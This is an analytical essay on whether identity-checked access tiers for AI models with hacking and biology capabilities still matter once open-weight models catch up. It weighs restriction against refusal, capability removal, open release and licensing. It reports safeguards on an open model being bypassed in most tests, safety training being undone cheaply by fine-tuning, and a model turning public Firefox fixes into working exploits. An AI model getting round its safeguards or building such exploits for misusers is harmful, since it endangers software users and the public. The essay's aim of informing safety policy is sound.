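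In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe a more worrying change. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because it could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help, and they report that GLM-5.3 is also strong at this. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells the restricted alternative, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other open models.

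The evidence for biology is older or less precise. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an August 2025 test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, in which OpenAI found that its open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model. The top models all scored within five points of the estimated score for human experts, so the test may have been too easy to show larger differences.

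In a more recent evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology, and refused none of the dual-use biology tasks (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Neither evaluation covers GPT-Rosalind, the specialised model family that OpenAI restricts, so its lead over open-weight models could be larger.

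If these gaps persist, identity checks restrict access to a particular hacking skill for roughly half a year. After that, a misuser who has waited can download a model with the same skill without forging a passport.

Hosting platforms can take down an open model after its release, which makes it harder for casual misusers to find, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. But removal doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

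### What defenders can do with the delay

A temporary gate can still prevent a lot of harm that grows with volume. If fraud costs $100 million a month and the gate prevents 60 percent of it for six months, the gate saves $360 million, even if it is useless afterwards. Delaying a catastrophe by six months is worth much less unless people use the time to make it less likely or less deadly.

Defenders can guard against hacking by fixing software. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. That is an impressive head start, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have the fix.

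Publishing a fix can even help attackers for a while. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes some security fixes before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backwards from those fixes to the flaws. With about $1,000 of computing power, it built an attack that could read a Firefox user's files if the user just opened a web page. The method worked against six recent Firefox releases. Defenders who use a head start to find thousands of flaws also need to get the fixes to users quickly.

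Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the head start as a race. It works only if the selected defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ the length of the window in years. If both times are random with constant rates, the chance that the defenders finish first is

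μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers take about a year on average to find a substitute (λ = 0.95). With a six-month window, defenders have a 74 percent chance of finishing in time if they need three months on average (μ = 4), but only a 32 percent chance if they need a year (μ = 1). The attacker and defender rates are assumptions, but they show that the same gate can be much more useful to a software company that updates its product every few weeks than to a hospital with old equipment.

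There are fewer quick fixes in biology. Companies that make DNA to order could tighten their screening within six months, but a new vaccine usually takes years. A short delay is therefore less useful for preventing a pandemic than for protecting a browser.

### Whether the strongest capabilities stay scarce

Even if open models are only months behind, supporters of gates can argue that those months matter. By the time open models catch up with one generation of closed models, the next is usually available. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and security, describes the gap in hacking ability as "real but narrowing" and notes that the best models are still improving.

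When models improve quickly, a few months can determine whether a model fails or succeeds at a task. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights in July. One task was to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

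The most capable closed models have since improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was offering to Blue users in August, never did. An attacker limited to open models might therefore be unable to break into a well-defended company that a restricted model could.

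But many criminals don't need the best model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the cybercrime economy, and that private AI agents could help with many of its tasks at once. A gang that attacks poorly defended firms may get all the help it needs from GLM-5.2. It could also afford the model. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched.

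The effect on actual crime is harder to judge. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls writing that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and concluding that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert still largely holds the earlier view, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, but is now nervous about it.

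If Lambert was right, restricting Mythos Preview prevented less harm than supporters of the restriction believe. But the calm after the open model GLM-5.3 arrived is weak evidence about what a leak in April would have done. Defenders had already had months of access to Mythos Preview by then, so the restriction may have helped produce that calm.

An identity check therefore matters most for tasks that restricted models can do and open ones can't. These tasks currently probably include breaking into a well-defended network but not writing a convincing scam email. An AI company should retest each restriction when a strong open model appears. If anyone can download the same capability, demanding a passport delays honest users and does very little for safety.

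### Comparison with the alternatives

A developer could refuse dangerous requests from everyone, remove the capability from the model, or publish the weights without verifying users. A government could license users itself. The table compares these options with access tiers.

| Option | Who could still misuse the capability | What honest users lose | Can the developer or government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
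| Access tiers | Insiders and people with borrowed or false credentials | Time and money, or all access if they don't qualify | Yes |
| Refusing everyone | People who get round the safeguards | All the work that the model refuses | Yes |
| Removing the capability | People who recover it, if removal was incomplete | That capability and perhaps related ones | Yes, by training it back in or using an older model |
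| Open release | Anyone who can run the model | Very little | No |
| Government licensing | Insiders and people who deceive the licensing office | More time, and perhaps all access for foreigners | Yes, though perhaps slowly |

If a developer refuses everyone, nobody has special access to lend, sell or abuse. This makes sense for requests that almost no honest person needs to make, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. Refusing all hacking requests would block much more legitimate work, because the organisations that found thousands of flaws with Mythos Preview would have had to work without it. Some people would also still find ways round the safeguards, without having to give their names.

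Removing a capability protects better against cleverly worded prompts, because the model no longer has the knowledge. But Wybitul notes that capabilities are hard to define and hard to remove without side effects, and that many methods only hide the knowledge. Wybitul suggests putting sensitive knowledge in a separate part of the model that works only for authorised users. An attacker who kept that part switched off to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge in it. Nobody had tested the idea when Wybitul proposed it.

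If removing a dangerous capability from a model worked well enough, it might survive the release of the model's weights, whereas training the model to refuse does not. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing.

Open release most helps the people whom access tiers exclude, including independent testers and laboratories without a sponsor. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, without depending on a few companies. Commey's model gives this argument some support, because at its baseline rates restricting a model delays ordinary defenders slightly more than sophisticated attackers. The defenders have a 50 percent chance of finding a substitute within a year, and the attackers have a 61 percent chance.

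Opportunistic criminals, by contrast, rarely have the means to find a substitute. Releasing the model gives them almost the full benefit at once, and the developer can't withdraw the model if things go badly. In Commey's simulations, the best release policy depends heavily on the assumptions, and each policy is best under some of them.

Restricting access for a short period before open release is a possible compromise. Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before it released the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On the earlier assumptions, defenders who need an average of three months would have only about a 14 percent chance of finishing within those two weeks. A window of several months would be far more useful, but competitors would release their models before Z.ai did.

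Government licensing would make the checks compulsory. A government could search criminal records, punish people who lend their licences, and apply one decision to every company, so that an applicant rejected by one couldn't try another. But fake companies set up by GAO obtained licences for radioactive material, so official vetting can fail too.

An American licence also wouldn't bind developers in China. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists coordination among countries and the validation of know-your-customer information as "wicked problems", which technical fixes alone can't solve. Feldman and colleagues suggest that US agencies could use funding conditions or export controls to keep the most capable biological design models on hosted services. They expect this to slow the spread of the riskiest tools, but some would still get out.
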